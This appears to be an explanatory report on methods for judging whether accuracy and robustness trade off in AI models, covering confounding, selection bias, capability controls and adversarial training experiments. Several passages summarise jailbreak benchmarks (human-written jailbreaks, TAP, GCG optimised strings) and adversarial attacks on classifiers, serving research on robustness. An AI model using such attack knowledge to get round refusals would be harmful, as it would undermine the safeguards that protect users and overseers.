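A correct parameter count can still be a poor measure of whatever links accuracy and robustness. Suppose the link is effective training compute, which correlates with accuracy at 0.9 and with robustness at 0.8. If nothing else connects the two scores, they correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Controlling for exact values of effective training compute would then give a partial correlation of zero.

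Now suppose that the analyst has only size, which captures 80% of the variance in the true common cause. Size then correlates with it at √0.8 = 0.894, and so

r(accuracy, size) = 0.9 × 0.894 = 0.805

r(robustness, size) = 0.8 × 0.894 = 0.716

partial correlation = (0.72 − 0.805 × 0.716) / √[(1 − 0.805²)(1 − 0.716²)] = 0.144 / 0.414 = 0.35

The remaining 0.35 is entirely spurious, assuming that the mismatch between size and the common cause is unrelated to anything else that affects the scores.

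| Share of the common cause's variance that size captures | False partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 95% | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.35 |
| 74% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.57 |

The example is plausible because its 74% is the share of the variation in compute that size explains among the 56 base models. More data would make the false result look more reliable. With 24 independent models, the 95% interval around 0.35 is −0.08 to 0.66, so a careful analyst would draw no conclusion. With 100 models, the interval is 0.16 to 0.51, which excludes zero.

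The common cause raises both scores here, so the false correlation it creates is positive and can't explain the partial correlation of −0.46 among the 24 invented models. If recorded size captured 95% of such a cause, the correct value would be −0.72. For a false correlation to be negative, the part of the recipe that size doesn't capture has to raise one score and lower the other.

### How strong would an omitted variable have to be?

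Researchers cannot adjust for a variable that developers have not disclosed, but they can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. In *Making sense of sensitivity*, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) start from the standard formula for the error that an omitted variable causes in a regression coefficient, which they summarise as "impact times its imbalance". Impact is how much the outcome differs with the omitted variable when everything in the regression is held equal. Imbalance is how much the omitted variable differs with the treatment.

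Impact and imbalance depend on units, and a variable such as data quality has no natural unit. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore express the omitted variable's strength as two shares of variance. In a regression of robustness on accuracy and size, these are

- the share it explains of the variance in accuracy that remains after removing size;
- the share it explains of the variance in robustness that remains after removing size and accuracy.

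Their robustness value is the point at which an omitted variable with equal shares would reduce the estimate to exactly zero. (The name refers to the robustness of a statistical result, not of a model.) For a partial correlation r, it is

f² = r² / (1 − r²)

RV = ½ · [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²]

For the 24 invented models, r is −0.46, which gives

f² = 0.2116 / 0.7884 = 0.268

RV = ½ · [√(0.072 + 1.074) − 0.268] = 0.40

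An omitted variable could reduce the estimate to zero if it explained 40% of the remaining variance in both scores, but not if it explained less than 40% in each. The same threshold applies to several omitted variables acting together, even if their effects are nonlinear.

The shares need not be equal. These combinations would also bring the estimate to zero:

| Share of remaining accuracy variance | Share of remaining robustness variance |
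|---|---|
| 21% | 100% |
| 30% | 63% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 60% | 18% |

The first row is the extreme case, in which a variable explains all of the remaining variation in robustness. Even then, it must explain at least 21% of the remaining variation in accuracy to reduce the estimate to zero.

It takes much less to make the result statistically insignificant. Cinelli and Hazlett give a version of the robustness value for this, which first subtracts an allowance for sampling error. The regression has 24 − 3 = 21 degrees of freedom, and the allowance uses one fewer:

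0.518 − 2.086/√20 = 0.052

where 0.518 is the square root of f² and 2.086 is the usual 5% threshold for 20 degrees of freedom. Putting 0.052 in place of f gives a value of 0.05. An omitted variable that explained only 5% of the remaining variance in both scores could widen or shift the interval enough to include zero. If membership of the same families reduces the 24 models to 12 independent ones, the interval includes zero already and this second value is 0.

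The R package *sensemakr* does these calculations, but they take only a minute by hand. The inputs are the t-value and the degrees of freedom from an ordinary regression table, because f is the t-value divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom. A reader can therefore check a published regression that lacks a sensitivity analysis.

### Is such a variable plausible?

The 40% does not show whether such a variable exists, but the sign of the correlation (−0.46) narrows the candidates considerably. To create a false negative correlation, an omitted variable must raise one score and lower the other. Extra training text and most post-training probably raise both, so leaving them out would hide a negative relation rather than create one.

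Practice on the test task is a better candidate. Suppose half of the 24 models, spread evenly across sizes, had such practice and gained 7 points of accuracy from it, about as much as the advantage of newer models on MMLU. Practice would then put these models 3.5 points above the average for their size and the others 3.5 points below. Accuracy residuals in this example have a standard deviation of 5.2 points, so practice would account for (3.5/5.2)² = 45% of the variance in accuracy that parameter count leaves unexplained.

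The variable's correlation with the accuracy residuals is 3.5/5.2 = 0.67. By the product rule, its correlation with the robustness residuals must be −0.46/0.67 = −0.68. The robustness residuals have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the models that had practice would have to be about 2 × 0.68 × 4.8 = 6.6 points less consistent than the others.

So the accuracy part of the requirement is easy to meet, and the argument depends on whether practice lowers consistency by 6.6 points. That would be surprising if the models had learned the general task, since ordinary fine-tuning improved both accuracy and robustness in the code-writing models discussed earlier. Such a drop is more believable if the models practiced the same few question formats many times.

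Another way to judge plausibility is to compare the unknown variable with one on record. Suppose that, after size, training tokens explain 30% of the remaining variance in accuracy and 5% of the remaining variance in robustness. An omitted variable of the same strength would change the estimate by a fraction

√(0.05 × 0.30/0.70) / 0.518 = 0.28

which would move the slope from −0.42 to −0.30 at most. An analyst who believes that tokens matter more than anything undisclosed could then argue that the negative sign is safe from any single omitted variable.

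Cinelli and Hazlett warn that informal comparisons of this kind can mislead, because leaving out a confounder also distorts the apparent strength of the recorded variables. They give formal bounds to use instead. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) adds that earlier methods of comparing recorded with unrecorded variables can give wrong answers when the two are correlated. Such a correlation is likely for language models, since a developer with a large budget can afford more parameters, better data, more post-training and more practice on test-like tasks.

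## Selected models and harmful controls

Controlling for every confounder can't fix a comparison if models were selected for it based on both their accuracy and their robustness. Suppose the two are unrelated across all the models that developers train, but developers release only those that do well overall. A released model that scores poorly on one must then score well on the other. Among released models, the two scores will correlate negatively, which looks like a trade-off between them.

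### How large a false trade-off can be

Let accuracy A and robustness R be independent normal scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and keep only the models for which A + R is above its average of 0. The derivation is easier with the total and the difference of the two scores:

T = (A + R)/√2

D = (A − R)/√2

Both have variance 1, and they are independent of each other. The selection keeps the positive half of T and leaves D alone. That half has a mean of √(2/π) and a mean square of 1, so its variance is 1 − 2/π = 0.363. Since A = (T + D)/√2 and R = (T − D)/√2, among the models kept

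covariance of A and R = (0.363 − 1)/2 = −0.318

variance of A = variance of R = (0.363 + 1)/2 = 0.682

correlation = −0.318/0.682 = −0.47

A stricter cut-off makes the correlation more negative. The last column of the table starts from a true correlation of 0.72, which size alone produced among the 24 invented models.

| Models kept, by total score | If the true correlation is 0 | If the true correlation is 0.72 |
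|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.72 |
| Top three-quarters | −0.30 | 0.53 |
| Top half | −0.47 | 0.38 |
| Top quarter | −0.61 | 0.19 |
| Top tenth | −0.71 | 0.02 |

So a study of only the leading models could find no correlation even where size has a strong effect on both scores.

Selection can produce a negative correlation between accuracy and robustness even if it doesn't follow their total exactly. If release depends equally on accuracy, robustness and something unrelated to either, such as running cost, keeping the top half of models gives a correlation of −0.27.

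Selecting on accuracy alone is much less harmful. It can't create a correlation between independent scores, but it weakens a real one because the remaining models differ less in accuracy. Keeping the most accurate half would reduce a correlation of 0.72 to 0.53. If the relation is linear, the regression slope of robustness on accuracy stays the same, which is a good reason to report the slope as well.

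### Looking for selection

Picking models by their rank on a leaderboard that averages several tests selects on the total if one of those tests measures robustness. Picking the ten models with the best general reputation does the same. The Pareto frontier that Su and colleagues used for image classifiers is an extreme case.

Developers rarely publish the models they abandon, so it is hard to know how much release decisions affect the correlation. The best evidence would be scores for those models. If adding them moves a correlation of −0.47 back toward zero, selection probably produced it. Other useful evidence includes a written rule for inclusion, or a plot with a straight diagonal edge and no models in the corner where both scores are low. If removing the weaker models makes the correlation more negative, that does not show that the original sample was selected, because the table shows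 the same change when the original sample is complete.

An analyst should also rule out chance. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared two safety tests for AI agents. One measures how often a model correctly recognises harmless behaviour in records of other agents' work, and the other measures how little of a harmful task the model completes. The rank correlation between the two scores was −0.64 across the first seven models and +0.02 across all 18. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Two unrelated scores would give about the same proportion, so the small sample is enough to explain the trade-off in the first seven models.

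### Trade-offs that a narrow choice can hide

Some years earlier, vision researchers argued about the opposite error. Several large studies had found that classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy, measured on new images like those in training, also had higher out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on shifted images, and one study found no trade-off anywhere. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) suspected that these findings were due to the choice of classifiers.

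Their main experiment used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals for training tumour detectors. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed used to train them, and retrained only the last layer of each with ten new seeds for one to ten passes over the data. This gave 1,000 classifiers of the same architecture and size. They also trained last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty for relying on the same features, to get a wider range of accuracies.

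For nearly every network, classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy as the number of training passes varied. The groups trained with the penalty showed this decline more clearly, but they also had a range in which both accuracies rose together. Teney and colleagues then plotted all ten networks together, using only the classifiers trained for ten passes. The points formed a vertical line, with similar in-distribution accuracies and very different out-of-distribution accuracies, and the inverse relation was no longer visible.

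They found inverse relations of varying strength on four of five other datasets, this time using only standard training methods. They also criticise studies that keep only the models with the best in-distribution accuracy, because such studies cannot find models that are more robust but less accurate in-distribution.

They explain this by saying that a model can learn a cue that helps on one kind of data and misleads on another. If cows usually stand on grass in the training images, relying on grass raises in-distribution accuracy and lowers accuracy on cows at the beach. In the earlier work on language models that they review, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy were inversely related on three tests of whether one sentence follows from another, where the shifts were severe. The two were positively related on question answering, where the shifts were milder.

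This is good evidence that inverse relations occur, but not that they are common, and Teney and colleagues say their frequency is hard to estimate. It also isn't evidence of an unavoidable trade-off. Teney and colleagues note that other methods, which give the model extra knowledge about the task, beat their best results on Camelyon17 by both measures.

Later work has mostly studied which features of the data determine whether the correlation is positive or negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on images of handwritten digits whose colour partly predicted the label. The correlation was negative when some training labels were wrong and the models trained long enough to fit them, but positive when the labels were clean or training was stopped early.

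Two other papers argue that the positive correlation depends on how researchers build their tests. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute it to tests that leave out harmful changes in misleading cues. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that it can come from pooling dissimilar test examples. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, the researchers trained thousands of models and looked for groups of shifted examples that the most accurate models got wrong, setting aside examples that were simply difficult. Searching for such groups is also a form of selection, so any group found this way should be checked on models not used in the search.

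### Mediators and colliders

Controlling for the wrong variable can cause the same kind of bias as a bad sample. A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. Controlling for it removes part of the effect, which is a mistake when estimating the total effect. A collider is a variable that two others affect. Controlling for it, or selecting on it, creates an association between the two even if they were independent. Release is a collider in the opening example because accuracy and robustness both affect it.

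*Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022) points out that selecting on a consequence of a collider has a similar effect to selecting on the collider itself. If overall quality determines how often people download a model, a study limited to popular models has this problem. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) argues that the word "collider" is too narrow, because selection can create correlations without causation. For example, the digits of π and e don't cause anything, but they can correlate if we keep only the positions where the two digits meet some joint condition. An average score is a similar case, because its link to its parts is arithmetic rather than causal.

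A variable can be both a mediator and a collider. In the next invented example, T is the amount of training text, Q the quality of the data, K the model's general skill and R its robustness. T and Q are independent, and every variable except R has a standard deviation of 1.

K = 0.6·T + 0.6·Q + noise

R = 0.5·K + 0.5·Q + noise

One more unit of text raises skill by 0.6 and so has a total effect of 0.30 on robustness. Controlling for skill removes this effect, but it also makes extra text look harmful, because among models of equal skill, those trained on more text must on average have had worse data or bad luck. Given skill K and text T, the expected value of data quality Q is 0.94·K − 0.56·T, so the coefficient on text is 0.5 × (−0.56) = −0.28 rather than zero.

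Controlling for ordinary accuracy can be right when a study isn't estimating the total effect of training. Boglioni and colleagues controlled for it to find out whether results on two shifted tests agree beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts.

### Capability scores

Analysts who don't know a model's size often control for a general capability score instead. In the best-known example, *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues used such a score to examine whether safety tests measure anything besides capability. The title is their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

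They computed the score as follows.

1. Test every model on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. Rescale each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across models.
3. Find the 12 weights, with squares that sum to 1, that make the weighted sum of the scores vary as much as possible across models. These weights are the first principal component.
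4. Use each model's weighted sum as its capability score.

For the 26 chat models, the scores run from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The component accounts for 70.8% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks. An average with equal weights would account for nearly as much, (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12 = 70%, because the benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.675 on average. In the discussion under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post about the paper, adamk expects that simple averages would lead to similar conclusions.

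Ren and colleagues correlated this score with safety tests and didn't use it as a control. Someone who did would be controlling for a mixture of accuracies. Suppose the accuracy under study is one of the 12, all 12 correlate equally with one another, and robustness correlates at k with each of them. Write M for their average. The covariance between robustness and M is then also k, and the covariance between the accuracy and M equals the variance of M. What remains between accuracy and robustness after removing M is

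k − (variance of M) · k / (variance of M) = 0

The calculation gives zero for every value of k, regardless of why robustness might correlate with the tests. An analyst could easily mistake this guaranteed result for evidence that capability "explains away" the correlation.

Including the robustness test in the average is worse. If the score is the average of accuracy and robustness, both rescaled, their partial correlation controlling for that score is −1 by arithmetic, because at a given average one can rise only if the other falls. If the average includes three equally correlated tests, any two have a partial correlation of −0.5.

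Wang and colleagues avoided this overlap by building their score from MMLU and GPQA, two knowledge tests that were not among the safety tests they compared. After controlling for this score, they found no significant link between three safety scores and success on customer-service tasks, though with about 20 models they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. They describe their results as conditional on those two tests, which don't measure planning or tool use. Using separate tests removes the arithmetic problem, but the score could still be a mediator.

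### Robustness and capability in *Safetywashing*

Ren and colleagues correlated each safety test with both the capability score and training compute, which they estimated as 6 · N · D where no published figure existed. These are their rank correlations for robustness in chat models. A higher score always means a more robust model.

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
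|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, word swaps and paraphrases chosen to fool earlier models | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word changes, chosen to fool newer models | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts people wrote to get around refusals | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote | −0.43 | −0.23 |
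| GCG | Harmful requests followed by an optimised string | −0.28 | −0.09 |

The correlations for image classifiers were similarly split. ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.98 with accuracy on naturally difficult photographs and at −0.42 with resistance to optimised pixel changes.

AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ measure accuracy on altered versions of existing test items, which usually follows accuracy on the originals. Ren and colleagues checked this by testing the same models on the unaltered AdvGLUE tasks. The correlation with capability was 0.62 on the unaltered tasks and 0.66 on AdvGLUE, so the alterations hardly changed it. The AdvGLUE correlation therefore mostly reflects the underlying tasks and is little evidence of how much the alterations reduce accuracy.

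The jailbreak correlations are uncertain. If the 26 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about −0.70 to −0.05 for the correlation of −0.43, and about −0.60 to 0.12 for the correlation of −0.28. Eight of the models belong to the Qwen1.5 family, so the true intervals are wider.

The same jailbreaks gave much stronger negative correlations with capability among base models: −0.79 for human jailbreaks, −0.79 for TAP and −0.62 for GCG. Base models haven't been trained to refuse, so perhaps the more capable ones carry out harmful requests more competently. Whatever the reason, a test's correlation with capability depends on which models are tested.

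### What a high correlation with capability means

Ren and colleagues write that a benchmark with a high correlation "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes". Three different situations would produce the same number:

- The test measures capability under another name.
- The test measures something else, and a common cause such as training compute or release date raises both.
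- The test measures something else, and greater capability really does improve it.

Shoe size correlates with children's reading skill but doesn't measure it. A typo test, by contrast, can still be a good measure of resistance to typos if larger models resist them better because they understand the sentence better. Correlating the test with compute doesn't distinguish these cases, because compute and capability correlate at 0.965 among the base models.

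The inference is much stronger when something besides the correlation supports it, as in the comparison with unaltered tasks. Another example is the Brier score, which people use to judge whether a model's stated confidence is realistic. One minus the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96 on MMLU. Ren and colleagues show algebraically that this happens because part of the formula shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. A measure without that part correlated with accuracy at only 0.20.

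*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a later, broader comparison of 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Rankings on reasoning tests often agreed as closely with rankings on knowledge tests as with those on other reasoning tests, which supports treating capability as one broad factor. BBQ-accuracy, a common test of social bias, also agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. But some benchmarks agreed more closely with tests of the same format than with tests of the same concept. A shared format, such as multiple choice, could therefore also explain a high correlation.

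### The case for reporting these correlations

Ren and colleagues mainly recommend that every new safety test report its correlation with capability. This recommendation doesn't depend on a causal conclusion. If a score normally rises as developers build larger models, a higher score alone is weak evidence that a developer has done anything for safety. The correlation can also suggest which problems will shrink without special effort and which will remain. Ren and colleagues argue that intuition is a poor substitute for measuring the correlation, because the verbal arguments for treating robustness as separate from capability apply equally to ANLI and to jailbreaks, even though their correlations with capability have opposite signs.

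They considered judging safety methods only with the model held constant, but thought researchers tend to abandon such norms once a test becomes popular. That worry is reasonable, but holding the model constant is still the better way to find out whether a method works.

In a comment on the post, shash42 objected that more capable models also tend to be newer and may have had more safety work, which would produce the correlation by itself. Someone could also lower the correlation on purpose by choosing models with particular safety training. adamk agreed that the correlations aren't causal and depend on the models and capability tests chosen, and thought the method makes most sense within one class of models, or even one family. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a score can correlate strongly with capability while hardly varying between models, so anyone reporting the correlation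 should also give the spread of scores.

### Choosing controls from a diagram

The back-door criterion already excludes most harmful controls. In practice, an analyst can work through these steps before looking at any correlations.

1. Name the treatment and the outcome.
2. Draw everything that might affect either of them, recorded or not, and include a node for whether a model entered the sample.
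3. Cross out every variable that the treatment affects, directly or indirectly, if the total effect is wanted.
4. Cross out any score calculated from the treatment or the outcome.
5. From what is left, choose variables that block every back-door path. A path that runs through a collider is already blocked, so leave the collider alone. If it has to be included for another reason, block the path that it opens as well.
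6. If the outcome affects whether a model enters the sample, look for the missing models. Adding more controls will not usually repair this.

Here is how the steps apply to the claim that fine-tuning on paraphrased questions makes a model more robust.

| Candidate control | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Include | Developers set it beforehand, and it may affect both who gets the training and how robust the model is |
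| Amount and quality of pretraining text | Include, where known | The same |
| Accuracy after the fine-tuning | Leave out | The fine-tuning affects it |
| Capability score of the finished model | Leave out | The fine-tuning may affect the tests in it |
| Leaderboard position | Leave out, and don't select on it | Robustness may affect it |

In the claim that general skill makes models more robust, skill is the treatment, so a capability score can't also be a control. The candidate controls are the parts of the training recipe that affect both skill and robustness, but developers keep many of them secret.

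## Testing a trade-off by changing the model

Researchers who train models, instead of only scoring released ones, can avoid most of the problems caused by undisclosed training recipes. Two versions that start from the same base model share the same pretraining, whether or not the developer disclosed it. The designs below are ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What stays the same | What can still differ |
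|---|---|---|
| Two released models with the same base | Size, architecture, pretraining | Everything in post-training, and the developers' reasons for releasing each model |
| Checkpoints (saved copies) from one training run | Size, architecture, random seed | Amount of training, learning rate and most recent data, which all change together |
| One base trained with and without a robustness method | The base and, with care, the amount of further training | Luck in each run, and how well the researcher tuned each version |
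| A grid of sizes, methods and random seeds | The same, at every size | Only the choice of family, methods and tests |

The gap between two released models reflects their entire post-training programmes, which may differ in dozens of ways. Any two scores that drift steadily during training will correlate across checkpoints, so twenty checkpoints from one run are closer to one observation than to twenty.

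A researcher can learn more from a single training run by varying the treatment within it, for example by training on half of a set of facts in one wording and the other half in five wordings. König and colleagues describe a natural version, in which researchers compared word pieces that just made it into a tokenizer's vocabulary with pieces that just missed the cut-off. The main threat is interference, because all the facts share the same parameters and training on one half may change the model's answers about the other.

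Training the same base model with and without a method is a much better test of a trade-off than correlating results across different models, provided that the control also gets further training. Almost any extra training could raise accuracy, so the original base model is a poor control.

### A grid that could show a trade-off

Suppose a researcher takes one family with models of 1, 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters and fine-tunes each in four ways, or arms:

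- **Control:** ordinary text.
- **One wording:** exam questions with answers, each always in the same wording.
- **Several wordings:** the same questions and answers, reworded on every pass.
- **Consistency penalty:** ordinary text plus pairs of reworded questions without answers, with a penalty when the model answers the two differently.

All arms train on the same number of tokens, and the researcher repeats each with five random seeds, for a total of 80 runs. The main outcomes are accuracy on new questions and consistency across rewordings. The share of questions a model gets right in every wording is also worth recording, because a model can avoid the consistency penalty by always picking the same option. A test with typos, which no arm trained on, would show whether any gain in robustness extends to other changes.

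The researcher defines a trade-off before training. In this test, a kind of fine-tuning counts as a trade-off if the 95% intervals for its effects on accuracy and robustness lie on opposite sides of zero. If any kind of fine-tuning clearly raises both scores, the broader claim that raising accuracy lowers robustness at a fixed model size does not hold for the set of changes tested.

If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation s, the standard error of an effect at one size is

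s · √(2/5)

If s is 1 point for accuracy and 1.5 for consistency, that comes to 0.63 and 0.95 points. Averaging over four sizes halves both, which gives intervals of about ±0.6 and ±1.0. More seeds don't reduce the chance error from the choice of test questions, so the test should have several thousand questions. Here are some invented results.

| Fine-tuning | Effect on accuracy | Effect on consistency | Verdict |
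|---|---|---|---|
| One wording | +4.0 ± 0.6 | −3.0 ± 1.0 | Trade-off |
| Consistency penalty | −1.5 ± 0.6 | +5.0 ± 1.0 | Trade-off |
| Several wordings | +3.0 ± 0.6 | +4.0 ± 1.0 | Both improve |

Two of the three methods raise either accuracy or consistency while lowering the other, but training on several wordings raises both, so the broader claim of a trade-off is false.

Suppose that these effects are the same at every size, and that the control models score 45, 56, 66 and 74% on accuracy and 58, 66, 74 and 81% on consistency. Taken together, the 16 averages would show a correlation of +0.88 between accuracy and consistency. At any one size the correlation would be −0.55, or −0.92 without the several-wordings arm. So even at a fixed size, the correlation depends on which methods are in the sample, while the effect of each method doesn't.

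Five seeds are enough to estimate the average effects but not much else. The interval for the difference in accuracy effects between two model sizes is about ±1.9 points, so this grid couldn't show that a 1-point loss in accuracy at 1B disappears at 27B. Claiming no loss also requires an interval narrow enough to exclude any loss that would matter.

The fine-tuning takes little compute. With 20,000 examples of 200 tokens, each seen three times, the formula C ≈ 6ND gives about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations for all 80 runs, or roughly 40 hours on one H100 processor. Searching for adversarial inputs would add a lot to this, and if the pretraining also had to be repeated, almost no one would have enough compute to run the grid.

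### Why robustness might cost accuracy

The theoretical case for a trade-off comes from image classification and is about adversarial changes. Tsipras and colleagues imagined a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. The input also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η·y and variance 1, where η is small.

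A single weak feature barely predicts the class, but the average of d weak features has a standard deviation of only 1/√d. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has the right sign more than 99% of the time, so a classifier that uses it is more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η = 0.06 can turn a mean of +0.03 into −0.03. The weak features then point to the wrong class, while the strong feature, at +1 or −1, barely moves. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can't avoid the problem:

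1. In 5% of ordinary cases the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. A classifier with a total error of 1% can fail in at most a fifth of these cases (1%/5%), so it must usually follow the weak features when the two conflict.
2. After an attack on a case where the strong feature is right, the input looks exactly like one of those conflicts.
3. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four times in five, and this time it is wrong.

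It therefore gets at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of attacked inputs right. In general, with an ordinary error rate of at most δ,

robust accuracy ≤ p·δ/(1 − p)

A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both accuracy and robustness. The conflict between them comes from the task, so adding data or parameters would not remove it.

Tsipras and colleagues tried adversarial training on real images. This method repeatedly finds the worst small change to each training image and trains on the result. It raised ordinary accuracy when they used few training images, especially for handwritten digits, but lowered it when they used the full datasets.

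Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image collections don't resemble this task. They measured the largest pixel difference between each training image and the nearest image from another class.

| Dataset | Usual size of attack | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
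| SVHN (house numbers, without three faulty images) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to attacks that move an image by less than r. Such an attack leaves the image less than r from its own class and more than r from any other. In the artificial task, the classes overlap, and the proof requires an attack as large as the distance between their averages.

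The proof by Yang and colleagues uses the distance to every possible image of a class, but a training set contains only some of them. They acknowledge this limit, and the networks they trained for robustness did lose accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on ordinary images and 0% under attack, while adversarial training gave 83.5% and 43.5%. The robust networks did much better on their training images than on new ones. Dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed that gap. On SVHN, it raised one robust method's accuracy from 92.4% to 95.2% on ordinary images and from 51.4% to 55.2% under attack. Ordinary training with dropout gave 96.7% and 1.5%.

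A smaller and a larger network were trained on MNIST in the same ways. The comparison here uses the strongest setting of TRADES, a method that penalises changes in a model's predictions under attack.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy, usual training | Ordinary accuracy, TRADES | Accuracy under attack, usual training | Accuracy under attack, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 99.20% | 97.54% | 59.83% | 93.68% |
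| Larger | 99.51% | 99.59% | 86.01% | 98.73% |

With the same method, the smaller network lost 1.7 points and the larger one lost none, so an experiment at only one size could have been evidence for or against a trade-off, depending on the size.

This seems to settle the theoretical dispute for these image collections but not the practical one. A classifier without the trade-off exists, but the methods available in 2020 often didn't find it. Later work mostly accepts this distinction. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) traces the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that work on new images and stresses the amount of training data. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes lower accuracy on ordinary inputs as a frequent drawback.

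Whether accuracy and robustness rise together can depend on the network. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) varies how often training uses unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Raising this frequency from the lowest setting to the next increased a ResNet18's accuracy from 92.1% to 92.8% on unaltered images and from 43.5% to 44.9% under the largest attack. In a larger WideResNet, the same change raised accuracy on unaltered images from 94.2% to 94.6% but lowered accuracy under attack from 48.3% to 46.6%. Differences this small could come from the random seed.

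The idea behind the artificial task applies to language more easily than its numbers do. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) traces the trade-off to misleading cues, as Teney and colleagues did for images. If a language test has such cues, training a model to ignore them should lower its score on that test.

### Adversarial training at many sizes

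Howe and colleagues found no reliable benefit from size alone in their classifiers. They also trained all of them except the largest Qwen2.5 adversarially. In each round, they attacked the current model to make 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data.

On several tasks, attack success fell from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds of adversarial training, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models became equally robust in fewer rounds, and so with fewer examples, but they needed more computation in total because each example took more computation to attack and to train on. Models that began with an advantage kept it, but the training didn't widen it.

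The training schedule may partly explain why larger models needed fewer examples. To use similar amounts of computation at each size, the researchers ran 60 rounds for the smallest models and 5 for the largest. They raised the attack from 8 to 64 search steps over each schedule, so by round 5 the largest model was training against attacks of 64 steps and the smallest against attacks of about 13. Larger models therefore faced stronger attacks in each round, which could help them improve in fewer rounds.

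Accuracy on clean data usually stayed the same or rose. When training and testing used the same attack, a gradient-guided search, every Pythia model kept or improved its initial accuracy. This is good evidence against a large trade-off in these tasks, across model sizes that differ by a factor of more than 1,000. A small trade-off is still possible, because the clean test had only 500 examples and a change of one percentage point is just five of them. Each round of training also included more clean examples, which may explain a rise in accuracy.

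Robustness to one attack didn't always extend to another. After training on attack strings at the end of the input, larger Pythia models also resisted strings placed 90% of the way through, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model of any size reliably resisted strings at the beginning. Testing only the attack used in training would not have revealed these differences.

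### Language models trained at a fixed size

Other recent experiments compare a language model with a more robust version of itself. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) covers five models that classify Arabic text. Adversarial training made them considerably more robust and lowered their clean accuracy by roughly 1 to 2%. It didn't change their parameter counts, but it lengthened training by 25 to 40%, so the more robust versions used more compute. Attacks with diacritics or look-alike characters were still very effective.

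Making a model more robust does not have to make it less accurate. In the earlier study of code-writing models, both kinds of fine-tuning improved robustness and accuracy. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied models that score texts instead of writing them, such as those that rank search results or judge a chatbot's replies. An attack on such a model succeeds if, for example, an irrelevant passage comes to outrank a relevant one. They trained each kind of model with several methods, including swapping words, inserting sentences and slightly changing the model's internal representation of the words. All the methods could improve performance on the ordinary task, and combining methods made the models more robust than single methods did.

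The training strengths that Tamber and colleagues chose favoured this result, though, because all three had lower loss on a development set than training without attacks. The medium strength had the lowest loss, and the other two were a weaker and a stronger setting. The study shows that a well-chosen strength can add robustness without lowering accuracy, which is enough to refute a strict trade-off. It doesn't show what happens when a developer wants more robustness than that.

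Adversarial training has reportedly often made models that write text less effective. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) examines this in Llama 3 8B by varying the number of attack steps in training and the strength of a penalty for drifting from the original model's answers to ordinary requests. It measures the share of attacks that failed and the model's compliance on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that can sound dangerous.

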